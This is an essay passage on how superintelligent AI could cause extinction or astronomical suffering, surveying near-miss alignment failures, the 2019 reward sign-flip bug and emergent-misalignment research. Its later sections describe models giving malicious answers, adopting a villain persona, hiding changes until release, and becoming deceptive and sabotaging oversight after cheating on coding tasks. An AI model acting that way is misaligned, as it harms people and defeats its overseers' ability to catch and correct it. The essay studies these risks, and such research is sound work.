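Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or cut lives short. On "equivalence views", nothing else about extinction is bad. On "further-loss views", the absence of people is also bad, because there will be no more happiness, art, science or moral agents. On "pro-extinctionist" views, the absence of people is better than their continued existence.

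Suppose a superintelligence persuaded everyone that having children was wrong, and humanity died out over 120 years. Someone with an equivalence view would not object if the persuasion was honest and nobody was coerced. A further-loss theorist would still consider the result terrible. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in the nineteenth century that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Most pro-extinctionists would welcome humanity's extinction in this case.

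If the superintelligence instead killed everybody violently, all three groups would condemn the killing. They would disagree only about whether the resulting empty world was worse, better or neither. People with equivalence views would also disagree among themselves about instant and painless killing, as in Smart's example, because only some of them think death harms the person who dies.

Metzinger's AI would face another difficulty even if everyone agreed to stop having children. Torres argues that people who knew they were the last generation might suffer despair and loneliness that no ordinary catastrophe would cause. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks humanity should die out by not having children, has suggested that creating some new people might be justified to make the decline more gradual. Like most pro-extinctionists, he rejects killing as a way to bring about extinction.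 A superintelligence whose only goal was to minimize suffering would share their view that an empty world is better, but not their objection to killing people to achieve it.

### The charge against utilitarians in AI companies

A more recent dispute concerns people who would replace humanity with happier minds. In the AI Frontiers commentary *Suicidal Compassion*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that utilitarians in AI companies endanger humanity. He criticises classical utilitarianism, which he calls total utilitarianism. If AIs could feel more pleasure per watt than humans, this theory would favour giving them all the resources, even if humans died out. Hendrycks cites a paper in which Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise that gives such AIs 99.99 per cent of resources and humans the rest. He suspects that utilitarians forced to choose between the AIs and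 humans would choose the AIs.

Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction, but he fears they would accept a risk of it, for example by releasing AIs with utilitarian values after the public had voted to keep humans in control. As evidence that such attitudes are common, he reports an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, though this is one person's guess. A total utilitarian also has good reason to fear an uncontrolled AI, which would probably not care about anyone's happiness, including its own. Hendrycks's argument is strongest against an AI that successfully adopts total utilitarianism, because that AI would face the choice in the table and pick the second row.

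A strict negative utilitarian AI would not pick that row. It would see no benefit in filling galaxies with blissful AIs, and any that malfunctioned might suffer. So evidence that AI developers want to maximize happiness is not evidence that they would end life to prevent suffering. Both goals are dangerous because, under either one, a person's wish to go on living matters only through its effect on how somebody feels.

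Hendrycks's alternative, Eigenism, gives more weight to those more closely connected to oneself. The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* asks whether morality could make you matter 360 billion times more than foreign strangers. An AI that gave weight according to its connection to humans would be unlikely to exterminate them, but it would probably do little for newly hatched fish or for animals on other planets.

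Torres argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the debate overlooks people who want to turn themselves into digital or heavily modified "posthumans". Torres expects ordinary humans to die out soon afterwards, because they would use up resources and be useless to the posthumans. That conclusion doesn't follow if the posthumans care about ordinary humans, but it is a fair warning about Scenario 2. If a superintelligence had to change people's minds almost beyond recognition to stop them suffering, some would regard the result as another form of human extinction.

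### Suffering as the only goal

The world destruction argument is a very strong reason not to give a superintelligence the single goal of minimizing suffering. Knutsson's comparison doesn't weaken it, because someone designing an AI can reject classical utilitarianism too. But most people who prioritize preventing suffering also care about other things, and an AI could relieve much suffering while following a rule against killing.

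It is harder to decide how strictly an AI should protect life. An AI that must never let humanity die out might keep a civilization going through endless torture. Allowing it to end life when things become bad enough requires a threshold, and Metzinger's superintelligence would conclude that we passed it long ago. Letting people decide for themselves avoids both errors for adults who understand the choice and can refuse, but it does not settle what to do about wild animals, or about a digital mind whose owner designed it to want to keep existing.

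## How could a superintelligence itself cause astronomical suffering?

A superintelligence could cause astronomical suffering without wanting anyone to suffer. The usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would need workers to build its factories and research to plan its expansion. If the workers could feel pain, or the research involved minds that could, the suffering would spread as far as its factories.

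### Workers that feel pain

Suffering subroutines could be anything from worker robots to small processes inside the AI's own software. The name comes from programming, where a subroutine is a piece of code that does one job for a larger program.

A robot building a factory on an unfamiliar planet would need something that served the same function as pain does in animals, since nobody could plan its response to every rockfall in advance. Tomasik writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that robots that avoided danger roughly as animals do might feel something like stress or fear. An AI could switch off a robot's physical pain to make it braver, but the robot might still be distressed by failing at its task.

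Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest way to get this behaviour, because evolution arrived at it. That is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would build, because evolution works by small changes to existing animals, while an engineer can start from scratch.

An indifferent AI would look for a painless design only if it benefited from doing so. Suppose a robot that feels pain takes 100 units of energy to build and run, and an equally good robot that feels nothing takes 101. A civilization that cared even slightly about robots would use the extra unit. An AI that cared only about paperclips would build the robot that feels pain on every planet it reached, to save energy. If the painless robot took 99 units, the same AI would choose it and no robot would suffer. The amount of suffering would therefore depend on which design is more efficient, which nobody yet knows.

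Sotala and Gloor also argue that a singleton would have no reason to develop empathy, which humans evolved because they had to live with one another. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2017) is a little more hopeful in a guest post on a philosophy blog. She suggests that a conscious superintelligence might respect us because it recognises that we are conscious too, as some people respect animals because animals feel. The comparison isn't very reassuring, since many people eat pigs even though they know pigs feel pain.

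The workers might even have bad feelings without any good ones. Sotala and Gloor draw on a 1998 theory by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson. In her theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing in fear, while positive ones such as joy encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships for later. If a superintelligence gave its workers everything their jobs required and aimed to stay in control of them, it might find their fear useful but not their joy.

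### Would efficient machines feel anything?

In *Will Robots Wake Up?*, Schneider argues that a superintelligence might do without consciousness. Most human thinking is unconscious, and we seem to need consciousness mainly for new tasks that demand close attention. Learner drivers, for example, have to think about every movement, but once experienced they can drive home and remember almost nothing of the trip. A superintelligence would already be an expert in every field, so perhaps nothing would be new to it. Schneider offers this only as a possibility and recommends waiting to see.

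An expert can still meet new problems, and a superintelligence would face unsolved questions in science, planets unlike any it had visited, and perhaps aliens. The link between consciousness and novelty may also be specific to brains.

Tomasik rejects part of the argument but accepts its general point for routine production. Once a factory was running, simple machines could repeat the same steps, facing few accidents and no hunger or predators. A few intelligent robots would supervise, and the AI would probably devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to research and strategy. Relying mostly on simple machines would greatly reduce the share that might suffer, but the number could still be enormous. Ten conscious supervisors on each of 100 billion planets would be a trillion minds, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today.

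Much simpler processes might matter too. Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, also by Tomasik, borrows a thought experiment in which the people of China imitate the cells of a single brain by passing messages over walkie-talkies. The brain might be happy and relaxed while the people were exhausted, with no way of noticing them. A blissful simulated person might likewise contain processes that suffered but could not report it. Tomasik thinks a utopia of simulated humans might contain more such processes than galaxies of paperclip factories, because brains are more complicated than production lines.

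This claim is hard to assess because nobody knows how to count the interests of such simple things. Tomasik gives the example of 20 programs that write data, one after another, to the same part of a hard disk. If we say each program wants its own data to stay there, 19 end up frustrated, but if we say each wants only for the disk to hold some data, all 20 are satisfied. We can't tell from the computer which description is right, and Tomasik is undecided about how much such processes matter. The worry about worker robots doesn't depend on the answer, since those machines would behave much more like animals.

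### Suffering inside simulations

An AI could commit mind crime, harming conscious minds inside its own computations, just by trying to predict someone. *Mindcrime*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI modelling a man called Fred. If Fred might be unhappy, the AI could test thousands or millions of hypotheses about him, some detailed enough to be unhappy people themselves, erasing each one that didn't fit the evidence. An AI that ran a thousand such models of each of 8 billion people would create 8 trillion minds.

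Prediction may not require so much detail. People predict their friends quite well without creating copies of them, and an AI might predict people using statistics. No experiment has settled whether a simulated brain would feel anything. Sceptics about computer consciousness say it wouldn't, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. The usual reply is that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, so a simulated brain would feel if feeling consists of processing information in the right way.

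Sotala and Gloor point out that an AI might also simulate the evolution of life to learn how often intelligent species arise and whether to expect rivals in space. If the simulated animals were conscious, one full rerun of Earth's history would repeat all its hunger, disease and predation. A thousand reruns would contain a thousand times as much suffering as there has ever been on Earth, which almost anyone would consider an s-risk.

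Computing power would limit how faithful such a rerun could be. Tomasik argues that simulating every physical detail of a planet would probably take a computer at least as large as the planet, so an AI with a billion planets could copy at most a billion worlds in full. It would more likely model the rocks and oceans roughly and save the detail for living things. Unfortunately, that shortcut would remove detail only from the parts of the world that can't suffer. For some questions, the AI could treat a whole herd as a single number, as ecologists already do, which would leave no simulated animals to feel anything.

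A superintelligence might also threaten to create suffering minds in order to extort rival AIs. A singleton would have nobody left to threaten, but its need to predict and learn could still give it a reason to create such minds.

Efforts to align AI could themselves encourage mind crime. Arbital warns that several alignment proposals call for detailed models of human beings. An AI told to work out what people would want after years of careful thought might simulate them doing that thinking, including those who found the experience miserable. To prevent this, its makers would have to tell it how much detail is too much, but they don't know what makes a program conscious.

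### What is known about whether AI can suffer?

Experts disagree about whether AI systems are conscious or soon will be. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in his book draft *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that nobody knows. He thinks the most advanced systems might or might not be as richly conscious as people within five to thirty years.

Surveys suggest that most specialists consider conscious machines at least possible. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) reports that in a 2020 survey about 50 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI, while 22 per cent rejected it or leaned against it. In a survey of consciousness scientists, 67 per cent thought machines could be conscious and 12 per cent thought they could not. These figures measure opinion about what is possible and are little evidence about whether any existing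 system is conscious.

Some researchers compare the design of AI systems with theories of human consciousness. One leading theory holds that a brain is conscious when information from its specialised parts enters a shared "global workspace", which broadcasts it to all the other parts. Engineers can build a similar workspace into AI systems, and some may already have. In 2023, Butlin and colleagues checked AI systems against indicators of consciousness drawn from several such theories. They concluded that no system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators.

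This method can only be as reliable as the theories behind it. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living cells won't accept a global workspace made of silicon as evidence of it. And a system could meet every indicator without being able to suffer, since it could be aware of things without minding them.

Asking the systems whether they suffer is even less useful. Language models learn from human writing, so they would probably talk about pain whether or not they felt any, and developers can train them to deny feeling it. Tomasik argued some years ago that a few existing programs that learn from rewards might already be marginally sentient. That is a minority view, but nobody has a test that could refute it.

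### Could aligning an AI mistreat it?

If AI systems could suffer, some of the methods for making them safe might be cruel. Bradley and Saad illustrate this with an imaginary brain emulation called Emma. Her makers cause her stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. They trick her into believing she has escaped, to see what she would do if she were free. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They also delete many copies of her. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and the infliction of suffering.

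Some of these would be hard to avoid, because a test of how Emma would behave when free works only if she doesn't know it is a test. Bradley and Saad apply the same reasoning to near-term successors of today's language models. They think even a 1 per cent chance that Emma has interests like a person's would be enough to require a justification.

One defence her makers might offer is that they gave her enough pleasure to make up for the pain. Bradley and Saad reply that this wouldn't compensate the deleted copies, and that doing a colleague a favour doesn't entitle you to punch them in the nose.

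Emma's makers could not avoid hurting her by designing her to welcome the treatment. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Mara Garza imagined a conscious spacecraft that joyfully dives into the Sun because its designers gave it that ambition. Even if building such a craft were acceptable, Emma's makers could not write her values in at the start. They would have to instill them through training, which is what hurts her.

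The makers' best defence is that an unaligned Emma might be far more dangerous. Bradley and Saad answer that people have often excused atrocities against outsiders by pointing to benefits for their own group. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the defence, but once a powerful system exists, refusing to align it could still lead to much more suffering than aligning it. Their argument is a better reason to delay creating such systems, which is what they recommend.

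The harm would be large but not astronomical in itself. In the story, the last stage of testing involves about 10 billion years of subjective experience, spread over many copies. The people alive today together live that many years in about 15 months. The total could become far larger if people then used billions of Emmas as workers, or if a superintelligence trained its own workers the same way on many planets.

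Schneider suggests that companies might avoid building conscious machines, since customers could accuse them of slavery. This would be the simplest way to prevent machine suffering, but someone would have to know which machines are conscious. Bradley and Saad note that companies have more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than the suffering itself.

### Suffering under human values

An AI could follow its makers' values faithfully and still cause suffering on this scale, most simply by caring only about humans. It might give every person a wonderful life while running its factories and simulations exactly as the paperclip maker would. A review on the website of the Center for Reducing Suffering found that documents on AI governance systematically leave out animals' interests, and usually treat animals as resources or parts of an ecosystem when they mention them at all. If these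 documents neglect animals, which are known to suffer, they seem even less likely to protect a worker robot that may not be able to.

A classical utilitarian AI would care about every mind that could suffer, but it might still cause suffering to avoid delaying space settlement. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay loses 10^14 potential lives. If painless robots took a year longer to develop than ones that suffer, waiting for them would lose about 3 × 10^21 potential lives. If one miserable life cancels one happy life, the AI would use the robots that suffer unless that created more than about 3 × 10^21 miserable lives.

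In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom instead concludes from his figure that utilitarians should aim to make settlement safe rather than fast, since a disaster that prevented it forever would lose far more than a delay would. This is a good answer for people who might still destroy themselves, but it is less reassuring about a singleton that had already removed most of the danger, because delay would then be the main loss left to reduce. The AI would at least have a reason to replace the suffering robots as soon as a painless model was ready, so the suffering might last only for the first wave of settlement.

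An AI could also lead to astronomical suffering by giving people complete freedom. Sotala and Gloor imagine makers who tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. (Even on Armstrong and Sandberg's larger estimate, there would be only about half a reachable galaxy per person.) If one person in a million wanted to torture others, about 8,000 people would each rule billions of stars and could fill them with victims. This is probably the easiest of these outcomes to prevent, because very few people would object to a rule against torture. But to enforce the rule, the AI would have to look inside private territories, and people would have to agree on which simulated minds it protected.

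People might also ask for simulations that happened to contain suffering, such as violent games with sentient characters. Tomasik is also concerned about suffering that nobody wants or notices, such as a spider eating insects on the ceiling while people enjoy a simulated party downstairs. Nature lovers might ask for whole simulated forests, with everything that goes on in a real one. An AI could fill these forests with animals that only seemed sentient, and visitors would never know the difference. But some people would feel cheated by a fake forest, and to give them what they wanted, an AI would have to make the animals sentient.

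### Locking in our blind spots

Jon Leighton and David Veldran argued in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (July 2026) that work on AI safety largely overlooks this kind of outcome. They divide the ways AI could cause large-scale suffering into human misuse, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. The last category includes an AI that expands factory farming, spreads wild animals, reproduces lives full of chronic suffering, or neglects suffering while pursuing some other measure of success. Such an AI would have learned people's values accurately, but would be uncontrolled in that people could no longer correct it.

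Some of the dangers they list under misuse, such as unemployment and addictive products, are far smaller than an s-risk. Their third category is more useful because it explains how ordinary moral failings could become permanent. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper sexual dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. Doctors and patients eventually changed their minds, but a superintelligence that had permanently adopted the earlier values might still be withholding the drugs.

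Leighton and Veldran want developers to prioritize preventing suffering, measure how their systems affect it, and keep responsible humans in control. Human control alone wouldn't remove the flawed values, since the people in control could hold them too, but it would leave a chance that they or their successors would reconsider.

Others hope that an AI could do this rethinking for us. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that it should follow people's better-informed wishes, which he called their "coherent extrapolated volition". Many people believe that it is wrong to hurt an animal without a good reason, but pay for farming that does so. An AI that understood both the belief and the farming could point out the conflict, and might find similar conflicts in how we treated digital minds. Arguments like this helped turn people against slavery, though the change took a very long time.

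But as Gloor pointed out in his reply to Metzinger, an AI could resolve such conflicts in more than one way. Someone who notices that they protect dogs and eat pigs could stop eating pigs or stop protecting dogs. The result would depend on which of their beliefs the AI treated as more basic. People might also dislike the AI's conclusion. The rulers of medieval Europe would have had to approve an AI whose moral views they considered wicked, and modern governments and companies may be no more willing to do so. Most customers want an AI that carries out their instructions, not one that keeps telling them their values are wrong.

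The AI would also have to be able to act on what it discovered. Tomasik compares an AI built to protect its goals from any change with one built more like a human. The first would treat a moral argument as we treat the digits of pi, as true but no reason to behave differently. The second might come to question its goals, though not necessarily in a direction we would recognise as moral. Leaving an AI's values open to argument could let it reject our cruelty to animals, but a bad argument or a clever opponent could then more easily persuade it to stop caring about anyone.

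## Can an almost aligned superintelligence be worse than an indifferent one?

An AI that cared only about paperclips would create suffering only where that helped it make paperclips. An AI whose goal involved people or animals might create minds for their own sake, and a mistake in that goal could make all of their lives dreadful. On his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik uses the term "near miss" for an attempt at alignment that almost succeeds, but whose remaining error causes enormous harm.

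### A reversed goal and a botched utopia

Tomasik calls his simplest case SignFlip. Suppose an AI's makers give it a formula, V, that exactly captures how good humans would consider every possible future, and tell it to maximise V. A cosmic ray then hits the computer's memory and puts a minus sign in front of the formula. The AI is as capable as before, but it now maximises −V. It therefore pursues the future that humans would consider worst, and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment.

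Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays. Tomasik worries slightly more about human slips, though independent teams could check each other's work. He gives an example from 2016, when hackers sent a fake Google warning to the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff about it, and one of them replied that it was "a legitimate email". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers got into the account, and an unintelligible reply would probably have prevented that.

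In Tomasik's other case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill space with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Each suffers far less than a victim of SignFlip because the AI isn't trying to hurt anyone, but the AI keeps building them until it runs out of material.

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, describes much the same failure, in which a programming mistake or loophole leads an AI to create conditions that are bad for its creatures. He adds that an AI could care about minds in the right way and still do terrible things because its beliefs or its method of making decisions were faulty. Sotala and Gloor also mention that an AI that learned its values by studying people might give too much weight to our habit of celebrating cruelty.

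Near misses also happen without AI. Some Buddhists release captive animals as an act of mercy, and Tomasik quotes reports that organisations order birds in bulk to set free while hunters wait nearby to catch them again. If nobody cared about birds, nobody would trap them for this purpose. Tomasik presumes that concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he thinks the balance could be different for a powerful AI.

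### One chance in a million

An AI with a reversed goal is a greater danger to people who want less of something rare than to people who want more of it. If an AI meant to make paperclips tried to eliminate them instead, it could not destroy many, because the universe will contain very few anyway. But if the future will contain only a small fraction of the suffering that is physically possible, an AI that opposes suffering can remove only that fraction, while one with the reversed goal can add a vast amount.

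Tomasik illustrates this with a future that would contain a millionth of the possible suffering. Call that 1 unit, so the maximum is 1,000,000. An AI that cares about suffering removes the 1 unit if all goes well, and creates the full 1,000,000 if its goal is reversed. If p is the chance of a reversal, giving the AI this concern changes expected suffering by

p × 999,999 − (1 − p) × 1 = 1,000,000p − 1.

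The AI's concern for suffering reduces suffering on average only if p is below one in a million. If p is one in 100,000, it adds 9 units of suffering on average.

The threshold depends heavily on invented numbers. If the future would otherwise contain a thousandth of the possible suffering, the threshold would be one in a thousand. It would also be one in a thousand if the default were a millionth but a reversed AI would cause only a thousandth of the maximum. If a reversed AI would cause the maximum and a working AI could prevent only half of that millionth, the threshold would fall to about one in two million.

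The calculation also assumes that a reversed AI would be fairly harmless if nobody had told it to care about suffering. That is true of a paperclip maker, but not of an AI with rich human values, because those values already count suffering as bad. Tomasik points out that replacing negative utilitarianism with classical utilitarianism would not help, because the worst possible world is the same under both. So the calculation is a better argument against teaching an otherwise indifferent AI to care about suffering than against adding compassion to an AI that already has human values.

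Adding compassion could still matter if it brought in new victims. If people came to care about insects and then built a reversed AI, it would have a reason to torment ants. Concern for animals could also make MisconfiguredMinds worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a computer that could simulate one human brain might instead simulate 28 cow brains. On that estimate, if a cow matters more than a twenty-eighth as much as a person, a universe of mentally ill cows would contain more suffering than one of mentally ill people.

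No simple goal is safest against both being reversed and being pursued with a mistaken idea of happiness. A goal that counted only happiness would be the safest to reverse, because the AI would then minimise happiness and could do so by leaving the universe empty. Without the reversal, though, that goal would lead the AI to fill space with minds, and if it misunderstood happiness, they would all be miserable. A negative utilitarian AI would avoid that outcome by creating no minds, but it would be among the worst to reverse.

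Tomasik has no settled view on whether the danger of reversal outweighs the benefits of caring about suffering. He suspects that this concern does a lot of good among people who will go on to study these problems, but he is less sure that anyone should try to build it into an AI.

### More alignment, more risk, then less

Tomasik thinks near-miss risk depends on alignment research much as tax revenue depends on the tax rate in economists' Laffer curve. A tax rate of zero raises nothing, a rate of 100 per cent raises almost nothing because few people would bother to earn, and revenue peaks somewhere in between. With no alignment research, the AI's goal has nothing to do with people, and the near-miss risk is close to zero. With perfect research, the goal contains no error. He expects the risk to peak in between, where the AI's makers may know enough to give it a goal about people but not enough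 to get that goal right.

A simple formula with this shape is x(1 − x), where x is progress in alignment and also the chance that the AI's goal refers to human values at all, and 1 − x is the chance that a serious error remains. The risk rises from 9 per cent when x is 0.1 to 25 per cent when x is 0.5, then falls back to 9 per cent when x is 0.9. The real curve could peak anywhere, and nobody knows which side of the peak we are on.

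The curve leaves out every other way an AI could cause suffering, and Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse overall than indifference. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, whereas a paperclip maker would simulate them whenever it learned something useful by doing so. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience might also create far fewer sentient beings than an aligned one, and so perhaps less suffering. But Tomasik allows that SignFlip, or a more realistic scenario like it, could be so terrible that even a tiny chance of it would make near misses the greater danger.

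How bad an indifferent AI would be depends on its goal. Gloor contrasts an AI that aims to make as many paperclips as possible with one that aims only to protect a single paperclip. The first would have reason to keep simulations to a minimum, because they use energy that could make paperclips. The second would have almost no other use for a galaxy's worth of energy, and might use it to study possible threats, including by running simulations full of suffering animals. An almost aligned AI could therefore be worse than the first but better than the second.

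### The night the reward changed sign

A small version of SignFlip has already happened. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the method. Human labellers read an extract with four possible continuations and chose the best. The researchers used these choices to train a separate model to predict a reward, r, for any continuation. They then trained the language model to maximise r − βK, where βK was a penalty that grew as the model's writing moved away from natural language.

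A change to the code then reversed the sign of the whole reward expression, and the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty within it. The two reversals of the penalty cancelled out, so the model maximised −r − βK and learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. If the penalty had been reversed only once, the model would have maximised −r + βK, which rewards unnatural writing, and produced nonsense. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit passages very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening.

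The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a training run, as workers in a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

The accident supports Tomasik's point that a system can get nearly everything right and still produce the opposite of what its makers want. It is much weaker evidence about astronomical suffering, because the model could only produce text, one set of instructions defined what counted as a bad result, and the researchers could discard the model.

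In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion of the accident, commenters disagreed about how worrying it was. One thought there was less than a one-in-a-million chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed, because such an AI would probably fail to learn anything and people could switch it off. Another had estimated the chance of a fate worse than extinction at roughly one in 3,000, and lowered the figure about tenfold after hearing this argument.

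These guesses can't settle whether p is above or below Tomasik's threshold. The person who started at one in 3,000 was recalling a rough impression that could have been off by a factor of ten. The one-in-a-million figure is for an AI that kills everyone, which is much easier to cause by accident than a universe of torment. The person who gave that figure avoided a lower one mainly because they generally distrust very small probabilities.

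The same contributor thought the bug would be more plausible in a system that already knew a lot about the world and then received its goal as a formula, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Today's language models partly fit this description because they learn most of what they know from text before developers train them to behave well. A sign error in the later training would therefore not leave them ignorant. But developers don't insert a formula for human values, and they test a model repeatedly before releasing it, so they would be unlikely to miss one that became abusive halfway through training.

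A clever enough model might hide the change until after its release. One reply in the discussion was that a model needs time to learn to deceive, and the error would be obvious before then. This is less reassuring if the model has already been trained on thousands of stories about liars.

### Models that learn to be villains

Researchers have since found a way to make language models malicious without reversing any sign. In the *Nature* study, some models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

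Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether emergent misalignment came only from training on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law, maths and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They asked each copy 44 test questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

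Training on bad advice in any of the subjects caused broad misalignment, while training on good advice caused none. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained only to give bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting as its first three.

The researchers also produced the effect in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers without showing it any examples. A reward is a single number, which carries very little information, so they suspected that the training had brought out something already in the model. Some of the retrained models wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona.

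To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, and then the 10 that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it suppressed the malice in the retrained copies.

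Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features in four models that anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the text behind these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds that the persona can be found in a model before the narrow training. The training seems to bring out a character the model had already learned from people's writing.

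A model can even take on this character without extra training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests with eight examples of risky financial or extreme-sports advice in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 were susceptible, though the effect also depended on how the prompt framed the examples.

### Is a villain the opposite of a good person?

A model that imitates a villain does not have reversed values, because villains in stories want money, power or revenge, and very few want to maximise suffering throughout the universe. An AI with truly reversed values would seek money, power or revenge only if that led to more misery.

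More detailed testing also counts against a simple reversal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. It measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, using 3,202 test items and leaving out those on the subject of the training. For 12 of the datasets, it also trained separate copies of the models on good answers to the same prompts for comparison. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often behaved badly in very different ways, whereas one would expect all eight behaviours to get worse together if the training had reversed everything the models valued. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the effect as broad but uneven from question to question.

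The villain explanation may also be incomplete. Domingues and colleagues list two rival explanations. Models may be responding to the intentions that the training data seems to imply, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. Each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody has yet properly tested them against one another.

The experiments do support a weaker version of Tomasik's worry. A model that has learned what kindness is from human writing has also learned what cruelty is, and training on a few thousand bad examples can make it less kind and more cruel. A paperclip maker has no cruel character to adopt, but a superintelligence with the personality of a human villain might hurt people for pleasure if it took over.

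So far, though, the change has been easy to see and undo. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Their bad training data was also artificial, and data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. This deception and sabotage would make a more serious error harder to catch.

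### Keeping V out of the machine

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposes making the first powerful AIs so unlike a torturer that no small accident could turn them into one. Yudkowsky uses "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk of a fate worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and turning the universe into paperclips. If an AI contains V, a representation of human values, a single flipped sign could cause such a fate by making the AI pursue the opposite of V.

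He considers giving the AI a decoy. Its makers could add a term to its goal that treats a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on it as the worst possible outcome. If the goal were reversed, the AI would cover the universe with such papers, and nobody would suffer. Likewise, an enemy who wanted to threaten the AI would threaten to write the string. This is close to the surrogate goals that researchers later proposed for bargaining between AIs.

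Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail. The AI would realise that the string was likely to appear only because its own goal singled it out. To keep the string from appearing, it would build a successor that didn't care about it, which would remove the protection. A better decoy might be a trivial event that happens occasionally anyway and takes little effort to prevent, so that the AI would have a lasting reason to watch for it.

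He prefers to leave full human values out of an early AI. It could do specific tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators had not approved, so it would never need a description of the things people fear more than death. If people labelled examples for it, they could mark both death and torture as "bad" without saying which was worse. If its goal were reversed, the AI might still kill everyone, but it would have no information about which futures contained the most suffering.

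This seems a sensible precaution for a first system, but it limits what that system could do for anyone else. An AI that could not tell a terrible life from a death could hardly set out to rescue billions of digital workers or redesign the lives of fish. It might help people survive until they could build a better system, but on its own it would not prevent astronomical suffering in the way some writers hope superintelligence will.

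It may also be too late to keep the information out, since language models learn about torture from the same books and websites as everything else. Developers can still avoid Yudkowsky's main concern, which is making a detailed ranking of horrors part of a model's goal. But the work on villain personas suggests that what a model has learned about cruelty can start to guide its behaviour even if nobody intends it to.

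### Failing safely

Gloor argues that much has to go right for an AI to produce a utopia. The right people must build it, choose good values and find a way to give the AI those values, and they may also need to solve deep problems in decision theory. Preventing only the worst outcomes should be easier. He calls measures that do this "fail-safe" because they reduce the suffering that follows if people lose control of the AI.

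Some of these measures concern the order in which researchers solve problems. They could work first on the methods of teaching an AI values that would do the least harm if they failed at their weakest point. This avoids the difficulty with Tomasik's curve, which treats alignment research as a single quantity. Work that removes the worst errors can lower near-miss risk even if alignment in general is far from solved.

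Gloor also suggests using dummy goals in experiments. Researchers testing an early AI have to give it some goal, and they could choose one that is easy to program, hard enough to measure the AI's progress, and fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly became a superintelligence. Developers would give up very little by doing this, although those who don't believe in such sudden leaps would have little reason to bother.

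Another measure is a fallback goal, a simpler and less ambitious goal that takes over if the main one fails safety checks. People with different values would have to agree on the checks, and the switch would have to happen at the right moment. The checks would also have to be independent of the main goal, because an AI with a reversed goal would easily pass checks that relied on its own score of how well things were going.

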